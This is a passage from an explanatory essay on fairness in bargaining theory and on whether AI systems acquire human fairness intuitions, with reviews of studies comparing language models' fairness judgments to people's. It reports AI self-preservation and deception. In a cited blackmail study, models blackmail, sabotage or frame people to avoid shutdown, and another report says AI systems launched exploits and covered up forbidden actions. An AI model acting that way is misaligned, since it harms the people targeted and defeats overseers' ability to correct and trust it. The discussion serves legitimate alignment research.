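which beats the others' average of a third once $e$ is above one sixth. The grid model in *Bargaining with Neighbors* gets a similar effect from geography. Players bargain only with those next to them and copy whichever neighbour did best, and equal division nearly always takes over quickly.

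Critics doubted that encounters would be correlated in this way. Players of the same type do often meet when offspring stay near their parents. But a greedy player that can choose its partners would do better to seek modest ones than other greedy ones.

A bigger problem with applying Skyrms's model to aliens and machines is that its players can't tell what kind of player they are facing. If players could see that some were green and others blue, greens could always demand two thirds from blues, and blues could always demand one third from greens. This arrangement would waste nothing, because the two shares add up to the whole, and it would be stable, because anyone who changed their demand alone would get less. Humans, aliens and machines could easily tell each other apart, so the model is better evidence for equal shares within each group than between groups.

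The players also differ only in their demands. None of them baked the cake or needs it more than the others do. If one did, many people would not think an equal split was fair.

In 2000 Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund modelled the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Each simulated player had two numbers, the share it offered and the smallest share it would accept, and played both roles equally often. Both numbers fell to almost nothing when players knew nothing about each other, because turning down a small offer only cost the player money. They evolved towards an even split when proposers could sometimes find out what a partner had accepted before.

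As with partner choice, reputation helps because turning down a bad deal can bring better offers later. Suppose everyone offers 40%, except to partners they know will accept 10%, who get only that. If they find this out half the time, a player who accepts low offers will be offered 25% on average, while one who refuses them will be offered 40%. The players don't need a sense of fairness for this to work, but they do need to share information about how others respond to offers, and to take turns receiving them. A being that only made offers would gain nothing from a reputation for refusing bad ones.

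### Fairness as a way of choosing

When agents deal with each other repeatedly, the number of possible stable arrangements is even larger. Each agent can respond to cheating today by refusing to cooperate tomorrow. If both care enough about the future, they can maintain any arrangement that both prefer to no cooperation, a result known as the *folk theorem*. If H and M had to divide a new unit every day, H's share could settle at 0.1 or 0.9.

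The British economist Ken Binmore thinks that this is the problem fairness evolved to solve. According to Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, our ancestors already had plenty of workable ways to cooperate, and needed a way to pick one when there was no leader to do it for them. He proposes that people do something like what Rawls described, judging rules as if they didn't know which person they would turn out to be. Without an outside authority to enforce agreements, he argues, this leads to

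$$\frac{g_A}{w_A}=\frac{g_E}{w_E}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are what Adam and Eve gain compared with having no deal, and $w_A$ and $w_E$ are how much they count. This has the same form as Aristotle's equity formula, and like Aristotle's it needs somebody to decide what makes a person worth more.

Binmore guesses that the weights began with relatedness, when families shared food, and that culture later assigned weights to strangers by treating them as if they were relatives. Rank still affects the weights. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, Binmore (2001) gives the example of a poor relation at a nineteenth-century dinner table, who would have been in trouble for taking too much of a favourite dish.

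He also expects the weights to drift over time until the fair division matches the one that hard bargaining would have produced. For H and M, that means benefits of 0.58 and 0.67. Their society would come to treat M as worth about 1.15 times as much as H, and H might sincerely feel that a third was its fair share. So two species could have the same formula and the same feeling of fairness and still disagree about who should get how much.

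Aliens or machines might also use a different formula for fairness. Binmore thinks that fairness norms equalise gains when there is no enforcer, but maximise the total benefit, weighted by how much each party counts, when a ruler or strong group pressure enforces agreements. If H and M count equally, the total $\sqrt{x}+1-x$ is largest when H gets 0.25, whereas equal gains give H 0.38. A species that had always lived under strong rulers could therefore have a different idea of fairness from ours, even if its members benefited from food as humans do.

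Binmore's evidence is that foragers from Greenland to the Kalahari accept no bosses and share food, especially meat, very equally. He infers that the basic procedure is in our genes, much as all human languages may share a deep structure, and that culture fills in the weights. But pooling the risk of a bad day's hunting would also explain much of the meat sharing. Human evidence can't settle what other species would do, and Binmore says in a footnote that a different evolutionary history would have given us a different procedure. His theory predicts that social species need some way of choosing among stable arrangements, but it allows that way to differ between species, just as countries have different rules about which side of the road to drive on.

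### Guessing what aliens would say

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that distant civilizations could agree on more than this, even if they never met. His essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without talking. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow and can't contact each other, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to expect it. Such an obvious meeting place is called a *Schelling point*.

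Critch applies this to moral questions. He asks what answer beings from every kind of successful civilization would give to "Is stealing good or bad?" if all of them were trying to give the most common answer. By stealing he means taking resources from an agent without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps:

1. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, so it is easy to imagine civilizations with a norm against stealing.
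2. It is hard to imagine a successful civilization that openly approves of stealing, because everyone would have to spend so much on guarding things.
3. This difference is easy to notice.
4. Beings who are trying to agree will expect each other to notice it.
5. So "bad" is the answer they would settle on.

Critch makes the same argument for the norm that mutually beneficial trade is good. Such a norm also works at every scale, between individuals, tribes or planets, which should help civilizations that have it to grow. He is less confident about questions that depend on a species' biology, such as those about sex.

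Critch's claim is limited, because a civilization of thieves could work out that "bad" is the common answer about stealing and go on stealing. The claim also leaves part of fairness unsettled. H and M would both benefit from any deal that gave each of them something, so "trade is good" is a reason to make a deal, but doesn't determine which one. Critch chooses questions with only two possible answers, one of which almost has to be more popular, whereas H's share could be any number between 0 and 1. Half is the obvious guess, but H and M could still disagree about whether to halve the goods or the benefit.

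One reader of the essay described a civilization of countless agents serving one central superintelligence. He noted that he already stops his own AI coding agents, and takes back their resources, whenever they go wrong. Such a civilization might think stealing was good because asking permission wastes time, or might never think about stealing at all. He suspected that Critch had picked the question because it matters to humans. Critch replied that he had started from the mathematics of boundaries between agents and their surroundings, and only then looked for the English word. His reply explains where the question came from, but not why a civilization without separate interests would ask it. The three AI systems with a single owner also had no separate interests, and so had no use for rules of justice.

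Another reader objected that a raiding civilization would call stealing from its own members "bad" and stealing from outsiders "good". Critch thinks the reasoning against theft within a group also applies between groups, since groups are members of larger societies that can also suffer from theft. This is convincing where such a society exists or the raiders expect one, but less so for a civilization that has already conquered everyone it is likely to meet.

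Unequal power also makes agreement harder. A reader of an earlier essay by Critch argued that the weak will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while a being that knew it was stronger than everyone else would have hardly any reason to. Most beings can't be sure how they rank, which should make the strong more careful, but the reader saw no reason for this to cancel their advantage exactly. He concluded that the norms of powerful beings should count for more, though not quite in proportion to their power. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* uses the term "cosmic host" for any beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. They might be galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligent machines or even gods. If everyone adapted to such a host, distant civilizations would converge on the host's norms, which could be very unfair to everyone else.

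### Where symmetry stops helping

Nash's rule already allows for unequal power, through the no-deal outcome. If M can secure a benefit of $d$ without H's agreement, the rule gives H

$$x=\frac{1-d}{3}$$

With $d=0$, H gets the third it had before. If M can secure half the unit alone, H gets a sixth, and if M can take everything, H gets nothing. The formula still treats the two alike, but it starts from what each could get without the other. Nash limited his theory to cases where both sides could gain from a deal, so it would not cover Hume's powerless creatures.

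The second difficulty is that H and M have no common scale of benefit. A benefit of 0.5 for H and one of 0.5 for M are both just numbers, and nothing tells us that they are equally good. Doubling all of H's numbers, so that its benefit is $2\sqrt{x}$, affects the rules very differently:

| Rule | H's share with benefit √x | H's share with benefit 2√x |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.38 |
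| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal gains | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Largest total benefit | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Rules that compare the parties' benefits can give H anything from a sixth of the unit to all of it, depending on a choice of units that neither side can check. Rules that ignore the units avoid this problem, but they can't reflect the fact that H is starving while M is only mildly interested. Even if H's benefit were a thousand times as important as M's, Nash's rule would still give H a third. The need rule depends on comparing how important the benefits are to each party. People do this roughly by imagining themselves in someone else's place, which works because their bodies are alike. H and M would first have to agree on a scale, and a scale that gave one of them more would give the other less.

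Symmetry requires equal treatment for every player but doesn't define what counts as a player, so they also have to agree on how many there are. If M turns out to be two machines, each with its own veto and its own share, an equal split gives H a third instead of half. Under Nash's rule, which now multiplies three gains, H's share falls from 0.33 to 0.20. M therefore has a reason to claim to be several players, especially if it can copy itself. The bee-people have the same problem, since their neighbours might count one hive where the bees count thirty thousand workers.

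Simple rules may be popular among humans because they leave less room for argument. In response to *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a reader suggested to Yudkowsky that whoever gets the goods could pay the others enough to make everyone equally happy. Yudkowsky replied that once people start debating whether the payment should be a dollar more or less, "soon people are pulling out the handaxes again". He thinks people overestimate what they deserve, so a complicated rule gives each of them many chances to push the result their way, and only people of good will can use one without a lot of political fighting. For that reason he sees some charm in equal shares as a human solution, but he would laugh at the idea that AIs able to inspect their own reasoning perfectly would have to use them.

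H can gain by lying under Nash's rule. If it convinces M that it never gets full, and that its benefit is $x$ and not $\sqrt{x}$, it gets half the unit instead of a third. An equal split gives H no reason to lie. An AI that could inspect its own reasoning might avoid fooling itself about what it deserved, but it could still lie to M. To use the complicated rules safely, the two would have to be able to inspect each other. Even if they then knew exactly how much each wanted the unit, they would still have to choose between a rule that gives H 0.33 and one that gives it 0.38.

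## What it takes for an AI to share a fairness intuition, and whether training can pass one on

M, the machine in the bargaining examples, had no ideas about fairness and had to settle everything with H from scratch. Real AI systems learn from human text and human choices before they divide anything, so they might simply pick up human rules. Whether they can depends partly on what we mean by sharing an intuition, which could be any of four abilities:

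- *Predicting*: the AI can tell what people will call fair.
- *Judging*: when someone asks for its own view, it gives the answer people give.
- *Acting*: it follows that answer even when another choice would serve its goals better.
- *Extending*: in cases unlike any it has met, it does what people would do.

An AI can predict a fairness judgment without sharing it. A language model that continues text well has to predict what both an egalitarian and a libertarian would write about a lottery winner, and it can't agree with both. Humans can do this too. A historian can tell you how a medieval lord would have divided the harvest without approving of it.

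Judging without acting is also common in humans. The Danish students who got the sugar-free drink supported welfare slightly more but gave away no more money. An AI might likewise recommend that three companies share 100 chips equally, then take 50 because its own answer was due at dawn. (An AI has no purse, so "cost" here means a loss to whatever goal it pursues.)

Finally, suppose an AI gives up chips every night to keep the shares equal. If the data centre runs short of cooling water, the AI might still take all the water it can get, because nothing in its training connected water with chips.

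### Two rules that fit the same cases

Suppose an AI learns to divide 8 units between two workers by studying thousands of human decisions. In every case the two had worked equally long, and people split the units 4-4. The equality rule and the equity rule both fit these decisions perfectly. Then the AI has to divide 8 units between A, who worked three hours, and B, who worked one. The equality rule gives 4-4 and the equity rule gives 6-2, and nothing in the training data favours either answer.

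Infinitely many other rules fit as well. If A worked $h_A$ hours and B worked $h_B$, we can give A

$$8\times\frac{h_A^{\,k}}{h_A^{\,k}+h_B^{\,k}}$$

units and B the rest, where $k$ sets how strongly the rule responds to work:

| $k$ | Equal hours | Three hours against one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equality) | 4–4 | 4–4 |
| ½ | 4–4 | 5.1–2.9 |
| 1 (equity) | 4–4 | 6–2 |
| 2 | 4–4 | 7.2–0.8 |

When the hours are equal, the fraction is one half whatever $k$ is, so the AI would learn nothing about $k$ from another million such examples. It would learn far more from a single example with unequal hours. If people split that one 6-2, then $k$ is 1, but the AI would still need to see an example with a slow worker to know whether they were rewarding hours or output.

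The example exaggerates the problem, because human writing often describes slow workers, unequal hours and arguments about both. But varied data can't rule out every alternative. The rule "give whatever answer the people checking will approve of" fits any set of approved answers, and it may lead to different behaviour only when nobody is checking.

When several rules fit the same examples, a learner may settle on the one that is easiest to represent. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) compared the neurons that language models use for two principles: treating groups identically, and treating them differently when there is reason to. Identical treatment used a smaller and more tightly coordinated set of neurons, which is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that models use it as a shortcut. The study looked at groups, not workers, so it is only weak evidence that a model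 might lean towards an equal 4-4 split. Children seem to have a similar shortcut, since they can deal out sweets one at a time before they can work out proportions.

### Can human data stand in for a human body?

The case for thinking that training can pass on fairness intuitions goes like this:

1. Human biology helped to shape what people find fair.
2. People leave a huge record of their fairness judgments in what they write and do.
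3. That record contains patterns that come from human biology, even where nobody mentions biology.
4. A learner that fits the record closely enough has to pick up those patterns.
5. So a learner without a human body can acquire human fairness judgments.

People blind from birth can learn from sighted people that orange is more like red than like blue. In the same way, a model that has never been hungry can learn that a starving man has a strong claim to a loaf of bread.

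Step 4 is the weak step. In the two-worker example, an AI could match every human decision without following the same rule, because more than one rule fits those decisions. People might find one of these rules natural because of the brains they were born with, while an AI without such a brain might find another natural.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader version of this objection in the online material for If Anyone Builds It. They start by noting that people wince when they see somebody drop a rock on a toe. They guess that our ancestors predicted each other by using their own brains as a template, in effect pretending to be the other person, and that they came to feel some of what they were pretending to feel. This way of predicting others worked because their brains were alike.

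An AI can't use the same shortcut, because it starts training without anything much like a human brain. It learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and it has to learn about people as things unlike itself. It could therefore predict exactly how B will feel about getting two units out of eight without caring how B feels.

They also reject the idea that we could raise an AI like a child. They agree that culture shapes human values, and doubt that people would have turned against slavery when they did without the Christian belief that God made everyone equal. But they think these effects depended on how culture interacted with human brains, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same events.

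In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the American blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky whether most children come to accept moral rules as their own because evolution prepared them to treat rewards and punishments as moral lessons. A girl scolded for grabbing the biggest slice might conclude that grabbing is wrong, or only that she should wait until her mother leaves the room. Alexander wondered whether an AI without that preparation would naturally draw the second kind of conclusion. Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at once, along with several other things.

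This objection shows that human data can't guarantee human values, but not that an AI will fail to learn them. Having a human brain doesn't determine a single fairness rule either. The German, Samburu and Hai||om children had the same kind of brain but shared sweets by different rules, which they presumably learned from the people around them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that all three rules are easy for a human brain to learn. Even so, the children's surroundings had a large influence on which rule they used, and an AI can learn about those surroundings from text.

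The objection is also stronger for some kinds of sharing than for others. An AI doesn't need to feel discomfort at unfairness to predict what people will call fair, and it can probably learn to give the same verdicts. The objection mainly casts doubt on whether it would act on those verdicts when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares think a general concern for outsiders is much more likely to develop in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI trained on synthetic problems and human text. So they give more weight to having a social history than to reading about someone else's. But their comparison covers only concern that appears spontaneously in an AI, and developers also deliberately train their models to behave well.

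Even if training succeeds, its effects might not last. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another page on the same site, argues that an AI that started out somewhat kind might lose its kindness as it became smarter and changed in other ways.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, is less worried. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he grants that the concern about alien motives has force, but thinks it applies mainly to systems that pursue some long-term goal as hard as they can, and he doesn't think we need to build those. If he is right, an AI that draws up hospital rotas could be useful without fully sharing human ideas of fairness. It would need to match people's judgments in the cases it meets, and to ask somebody when a case looks strange.

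### Learning to share onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents on people's actions rather than their writing. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook onion soups. Each soup took three onions and earned 10 points.

In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove. The cook on the other side of the kitchen was a bot, though the players didn't know that. It had to walk much further for onions, and it called for help when it passed the counter between them empty-handed. A player could leave an onion on the counter for the other cook, but this took time and so lost the player some points. The players' pay did not depend on their points.

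Latino players gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. Culture may not explain the whole difference, because gender also seems to have influenced how people played, and women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players.

The researchers then used *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward for certain results and learns how to behave from that. The inverse method starts with a person's behaviour and estimates what reward they seemed to be pursuing. The data were 2,958 short stretches of play in which somebody picked up an onion and carried it somewhere. In 476 of these (16%), the onion ended up on the shared counter.

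One agent learned from the Latino players and another from the White players. The agent that learned from the Latino players valued sharing more, both in the original kitchen and, without further training, in six kitchens with new layouts.

The researchers also gave the agents a task about donating money. An agent started with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour started with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lost 1 or 2 units to expenses (1.2 on average), and the agent chose whether to donate a unit. The agent's pay averaged about 1.25 units a step and the neighbour's only 0.25, so the neighbour would soon run out of money, while the agent had very little to spare.

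In this task, an agent gave its own money a weight of 1. It gave its neighbour's money a weight of 0.27 if it had learned from Latino players and 0.08 if it had learned from White players. The neighbour weights work rather like relatedness in Hamilton's rule, and the agent with the larger one donated more often.

The agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out, which resembles the need rule. At least some of this pattern probably came from the definition of "having the resource" and not from the human players. The researchers counted anyone with more than zero as having it, so giving an extra unit to a neighbour who already had some money brought no immediate reward.

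Oliveira and colleagues also decided by hand that money in the new task corresponded to onions in the old one. Working out such correspondences is a large part of extending a judgment to a new case, and here people did it for the agents. No people played the donation game, so the experiment can't show whether Latino players would have given more. The researchers acknowledge both limits and add that Maasai men have played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so behaviour in one game may be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

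The onion data have the same gap as the 4-4 splits. They all come from the first round, when the human player had the better side of the kitchen, so "help the other cook" and "make up for the other cook's bad position" fit them equally well. Only the second motive has much to do with fairness. Putting the agents on the bad side, next to a cook with a short walk, would help tell the two motives apart.

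Still, these agents give up something of their own for another agent without being able to predict or judge anything. A system can therefore act generously without the first two abilities in the list.

### When people know they are teaching

The argument that training can pass on a fairness intuition also depends on the data reflecting people's ordinary judgments. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Participants played 24 rounds with a partner, either an AI or another person. In each round, the partner offered them between one and six dollars out of ten, and if they refused, both got nothing. The researchers counted offers of three dollars or less as unfair.

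In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, while a control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI refused more unfair offers than the control group ($p = 0.01$), but the groups did not differ detectably on fair offers.

These people might only have wanted a more generous opponent next time. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 who were told that only other people would face the AI. They refused unfair offers about as often as the 127 people who expected to face it themselves, and both groups refused more often than the 101 people in the control group ($p < 0.001$). The published test statistics imply a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.4 in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second, much larger than most of the effects of hunger.

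Being fair cost participants little money, however. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing three dollars cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and well under a cent on average. People in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them about the AI, which may have made them feel watched. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that people may have trained the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

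Whatever the reason, an AI that learned from these choices would learn a stricter standard than people normally apply. As an invented example, suppose people normally accept three dollars out of ten 80% of the time, but only 60% of the time when they think they are training an AI, and always accept five. With ordinary people, a proposer that maximizes its own money would offer three dollars, because that earns it $5.60 on average and an even split earns $5. A proposer that learned from the stricter choices would estimate that offering three earns only $4.20, so it would offer five.

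That AI would look fair without caring about fairness. Its offers would match an equality rule as long as people could refuse them, but it would keep all ten dollars if it met someone who, like Hume's powerless creatures, had to accept whatever it gave.

Some people also teach an AI worse behaviour than they would normally show. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Most of the text that language models learn from comes from people who weren't trying to train an AI. But they usually wrote for an audience, and what people write about fairness in public may be nobler, or more self-serving, than what they do.

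### Do trained values spread to new situations?

*Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling generalization the fundamental challenge of AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the values their developers intend. Pachocki worries that these systems will face situations less and less like those in their training, and may not apply the values they learned in training.

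The best evidence on this point comes from a study of blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave older versions of Claude further training at Anthropic and then tested them on fictional dilemmas. In these, the model could advance its goals, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of the kind in 22% of cases before the extra training. The researchers compared several kinds of training text, which they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

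| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour had fairly little effect when the examples didn't include the reasons for it. The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though they were the least similar to the test. In them, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The model trained on the advice also did better than the others on a broader check of behaviour.

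Training on cases like the test produced good behavior that carried over less reliably to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. It resembles the difference between predicting and judging, since the model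 could describe Claude's values without fully reporting them as its own.

In a more recent and less encouraging update from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. A failure to extend trained values to new situations is only one possible cause. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that Claude would still do harm in situations their tests missed.

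Neither is specifically about fairness. Refusing to blackmail someone means avoiding a plain wrong, whereas the AI with 8 units has to choose between two rules, both of which decent people use. A model could pass every blackmail test and still divide the units in a way most people would reject.

But the finding about reasons suggests a way around the two-rules problem. A 4-4 split between equal workers fits both equity and equality. The explanation "half each, because we worked the same hours" fits only equity, while "half each, because there are two of us" fits only equality. A learner can therefore use the reasons to infer which rule people had in mind, even when every division in the data is the same.

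Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model only on 4-4 splits between equal workers, telling one copy that the shares are equal because the workers put in the same hours and the other that they are equal because there are two people. They would then ask both copies to divide 8 units between someone who worked three hours and someone who worked one. If the reasons carry over, the first copy should answer 6-2 and the second 4-4. Looking at the divisions would be better than asking the models which rule they use, because Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

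## How AI models' fairness judgments compare with people's

The most direct way to compare a language model's fairness judgments with people's is to show both the same divisions and ask the same question. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) started with answers given in 2024 by 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. Each person had imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and judged ten ways of dividing it. They then put each model in the same position 150 times, once for each person, with the same divisions in the same order.

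In one division of treasure among four pirates, you get a jacket and a rum barrel, worth $58 to you. The other pirates get bundles worth $17, $73 and $93 to you. Do you find your share acceptable? It is slightly less than $60.25, a quarter of what the whole treasure is worth to you ($241), and you would rather have two of the other bundles.

### Three standards for a share

Suppose A, B and C share a lamp, a clock, a kettle and a cup. A values these at 7, 5, 4 and 2, or 18 altogether. B and C may value them quite differently, so researchers judge each person's share by that person's own values. They use three main standards:

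- A share is *proportional* if it is worth at least an equal fraction of the whole to the person who gets it. For A, that means at least 6.
- A division is *envy-free* if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own.
- A person's *maximin share* is the most they could be sure of if they sorted the items into one bundle per person and then got the worst bundle. A would do best to put the lamp in one bundle, the clock in another, and the kettle and cup in the third. The worst of these is worth 5, so A's maximin share is 5.

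If A, B and C each take one of these three bundles, A's view of the result depends on which one A gets:

| A gets | Value to A | At least the maximin share? | Proportional? | Free of envy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Kettle and cup | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lamp | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If someone thinks no other bundle is better than their own, theirs must be worth at least the average, so an envy-free division of all the items is always proportional. Dividing a pie equally meets all three standards when everyone likes pie equally. With lamps and clocks, there may be no envy-free division, and people then have to settle for a weaker standard.

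### Stricter pirates

Han and colleagues counted a share as judged fair if the person or model called it acceptable or, in some versions, declined to swap it for another pirate's. These are the results for five of the seven models in the main comparison:

| Kind of share | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
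| Proportional | 66% | 58% | 64% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Maximin share, but less than proportional | 46% | 42% | 19% | 11% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

People and models ranked the three kinds of share in the same order, but most of the models distinguished between them much more sharply. People accepted a maximin share almost half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra almost never did.

The strongest models also reacted more than people did to what the other pirates got. The researchers estimated that DeepSeek-R1 accepted 98% of proportional shares when it could see only its own bundle, but 41% when it could see everyone's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 57%, while people's rose slightly, from 94% to 98%.

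People accepted about 98% of shares worth at least half the treasure, which is at least twice what an equal division would give them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all of them. In a version where the four had won the items as a reward, the researchers told the model that it was a generous person who cared about others, and it then accepted only 37% of these large shares. So the model could turn down more than an equal share, but it did so only when its instructions encouraged it to.

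Overall, the models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4) of the time. Larger or stronger models did no better. Phi-4 is a fairly small model from Microsoft, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest, reached 61%.

These figures sound worse than they are, because people also disagree with each other. If 46% of people accept a maximin share, two people picked at random will give the same answer only about half the time (0.46² + 0.54² ≈ 0.50), ignoring differences between questions. A model that rejected every such share would match 54% of people's answers. So a model can agree with individuals about as often as people agree with each other and still misrepresent what people in general think, in this case by implying that everyone rejects a share that nearly half would accept.

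The models may be stricter partly because they do the arithmetic better. A person who gets $58 out of $241 may not bother to work out that a quarter is $60.25. When DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 were shown only their own bundle, they mostly checked in their written reasoning whether it came to a quarter of the total.

### Swaps

In one version of the task, the pirates also knew how much the others valued each bundle, and could swap with one of them. When a swap would leave neither pirate worse off, every model swapped more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Most of the models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while a substantial fraction of people did. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

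Han and colleagues think the people who swapped at a loss may have cared about the other pirates. Some may have, but people who misread the numbers would also miss good swaps and make bad ones. The treasure was also imaginary, so people gave up nothing real by being generous.

The question was also about acceptability, which isn't quite the same as fairness. Someone might accept an unfair share because it isn't worth arguing about. The models approved fewer shares when the researchers replaced "acceptable" with "fair" in the question.

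The study leaves out need and merit, so it can't test whether models share the human intuition that effort deserves a reward. In its pirate scenario, the pirates found the treasure together and nobody worked harder than anyone else. A version with refugees dividing disaster supplies came closest to testing need. In that version, Phi-4's acceptance of proportional shares fell from 100% to 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of maximin shares rose from 7% to 43%. No people judged this version, so we don't know which model moved closer to human judgments.

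### Training on human answers

Han and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3 on 1,190 human judgments of 298 divisions. They then tested the models on 74 divisions that weren't in the training data.

After training, Phi-4 seemed to improve on questions about whether a share was acceptable when all the bundles were shown. It had mostly answered no before training, and afterwards it always answered yes. Its score rose because most people also answer yes, but it no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones. Phi-4 didn't improve on the swap questions, and Gemma 3's accuracy on those fell by more than 40%.

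Phi-4 had learned to always say yes, which fitted the examples fairly well but wasn't the rule people followed. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of data and don't conclude that such training can never work. Their examples also gave only answers, without the reasons that made training more effective in Anthropic's blackmail experiments.

### Dividing things for other people

A recipient may judge a division strictly because its own share is at stake. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) instead asked models to divide items among others as an outsider. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 study, and asked each model every problem 100 times.

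In one problem, A, B and C share three items and 5 units of money. The items are worth these amounts to them:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose A gets the first item, B the second and C the third, so that they have 45, 40 and 45. If B also gets the money, everyone has 45, but C envies A because A's item would be worth 50 to C. If C gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, but the totals are unequal, at 45, 40 and 50.

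Of the people who answered, 55% made everyone equally satisfied and 13% chose the envy-free division. GPT-4o chose equal satisfaction in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. Gemini chose the envy-free division in 4% of its answers, and the other three models never did. In another problem, a third of the people found the one division that gave everyone equal satisfaction. GPT-4o found it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

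Across all ten problems, the models favoured divisions that avoided envy or were efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. People more often made everyone equally satisfied, even when this wasted something.

GPT-4o and Claude did much better when they could choose from a list of four or five answers. GPT-4o picked the equal-satisfaction division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever picked it.

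GPT-4o and Claude seem to have recognised the answer people liked but failed to find it themselves. In their explanations, they gave items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leaves everyone equally satisfied. They resemble the children who can't yet divide sweets in proportion to work. Gemini and Llama apparently preferred something else, since they didn't choose the equal division even when it was offered.

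In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found that several models tended to raise the total benefit instead of spreading it equally when told to be fair. Models followed a particular standard best when the prompt gave the formula and left out the word "fair", because the word brought in the model's own interpretation of fairness.

*Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of this work by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, tried the same numbers in different settings. The models' judgments changed little whether siblings were dividing a dead parent's heirlooms or teams in a company were dividing machines. People tend to weigh fairness rules differently in different settings, so the models may differ from people here, but no people did the same task.

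### Sharing money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a pot of money to share with another player. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept the whole pot, so it had no selfish reason to offer anything. Most models offered about half when playing for themselves. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

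The researchers used a formula to estimate how much each model disliked having more than the other player. If the model gives away a fraction $p$ of the pot, up to a half, the formula values the result at

$$(1-p)-\alpha(1-2p)$$

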